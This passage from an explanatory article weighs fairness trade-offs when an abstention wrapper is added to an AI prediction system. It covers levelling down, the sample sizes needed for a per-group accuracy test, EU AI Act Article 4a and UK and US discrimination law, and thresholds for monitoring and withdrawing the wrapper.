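Exempting the rare group is the best option under the first standard, since it helps the majority and harms nobody. It also does the least total harm if all errors count equally. But moving the specialists brings the groups' accuracy much closer together. Compared with exempting the rare group, it produces 45 fewer correct results for the majority and 16 more for the rare group, so it would do less total harm if an error in the rare group were more than 2.8 times (45/16) as harmful as one in the majority. It would still fail the first standard, because the majority does slightly worse than with no wrapper.

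If the system can't identify the rare group in use, the hospital can't exempt that group from the wrapper. If it also has no specialists to move, it must choose between no wrapper and a wrapper for everyone. The first two standards favour no wrapper, while counting all errors equally favours the wrapper by 11 correct results.

#### Making the better-off group worse

Only the last option makes accuracy exactly equal, but it helps nobody and adds 1,201 errors in the majority compared with exempting the rare group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down". A cancer screening system designed for equal sensitivity across groups with the least loss of accuracy will usually find more cancers in the worse-off group but miss more in the better-off one.

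Moving specialists also harms the majority somewhat, but it helps the rare group. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses that limited resources make unavoidable from losses that serve only to reduce a gap. An approval committee can ask who would benefit from any proposed loss, since equality alone is a weak reason to accept a loss that helps nobody.

#### Turning the first standard into a test

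With many groups, at least one will probably appear worse off by chance. A practical version of the first standard sets a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and requires good evidence that no group loses more than that.

This takes a lot of data. If the wrapper changes whether the result is correct in 17% of a group's cases and has no real effect on its accuracy, the number of cases needed is roughly

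n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.17 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,600

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of wrongly approving a wrapper that lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of approving one with no effect. For a group that makes up 2% of cases, random sampling would take about 130,000 cases. A developer who can't collect that many could exempt the group from the wrapper until more data come in, or start with a limited release that stores the base model's answers.

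### Legal limits on using protected traits

Testing a system by race or disability is legally different from using those traits to decide how it treats someone.

An amendment to the EU's AI Act has made testing easier. It was adopted on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says a new Article 4a permits the exceptional use of sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity and health, to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data only when strictly necessary and when synthetic or anonymous data would be inadequate. They must protect it with strong security and delete it once they have corrected the bias. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green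 light* (2026), the permission extends to providers and deployers of other AI systems, under strict safeguards.

Article 4a doesn't clearly authorise a system to look up each new patient's ethnicity to choose a threshold. Its duty to delete the data after correcting the bias fits a one-off audit much better than a rule that needs every patient's ethnicity. A developer who wants such thresholds would have to justify them separately under data protection and equality law. Methods that use group labels only in training may be easier to defend.

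The same amendment delayed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the new deadlines in 2027 and 2028. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Sargeant and colleagues list group-specific thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives to abstention. But under UK law, a threshold that depends directly on race or sex could raise a question of direct discrimination, which an organisation generally can't justify by pointing to good results. Public bodies in Britain also have a duty to investigate possible bias. In a facial recognition case, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check the software for racial or sex bias, even though nobody had proved there was any.

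In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring filter with a separate threshold for each race would conflict with that rule. The provision covers only employment, so hospitals, lenders and chatbot companies need advice on the federal and state rules for their own products.

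### Monitoring and withdrawal

Approval applies to one combination of model, wrapper, fallback and users. A new model version, a changed threshold, different staff or a new mix of cases can invalidate it, so each of these changes should trigger a new paired test.

Between tests, the operator can track each group's interception rates and waiting times weekly, where the law allows it to hold the group data. A sudden rise is a reason to investigate. The operator also needs to keep reviewing a random sample of each group's intercepted cases, as in the original audit. A smaller sample of uncaught errors would show whether under-blocking is getting worse.

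When a person reviews a model's prediction, Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the model's uncertainty, whether the wrapper intervened, and whether the person agreed with the prediction and why. These records can reveal a reviewer who approves everything or overrides one group's predictions unusually often.

The operator should set the limits for action before release. Here is one possible set:

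| What the operator finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A group's interception rate doubles | Reviews a fresh sample within a week |
| The fallback does worse than the base model on a group's sampled cases, but the difference could be chance | Collects more cases from the group |
| There is strong evidence that a group's loss exceeds the agreed margin | Stops intercepting that group's cases or changes the fallback |
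| The wrapper causes a death or serious injury | Pauses the relevant part immediately and investigates |
| Several groups are losing, or the operator can't find the cause | Withdraws the wrapper |

Repeated checks create false alarms, just as testing many groups does. For twelve monthly tests, the Bonferroni correction gives a monthly cutoff of about 0.4%. If the wrapper changes 18 results in a month's sample, 15 spoiled answers and 3 repaired ones would be significant at that cutoff in a one-sided test, but 14 and 4 would not. Severe harm to one person should trigger a review without waiting for a statistical test.

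The operator also needs a safe replacement in case the wrapper has to be withdrawn. Turning off a threshold might let doctors see every prediction again, which could be acceptable, but turning off an insulin shield could expose patients to dangerous doses. Before release, the operator should choose and test this replacement, such as an earlier version or ordinary care without AI, and name someone with the authority to make the switch.
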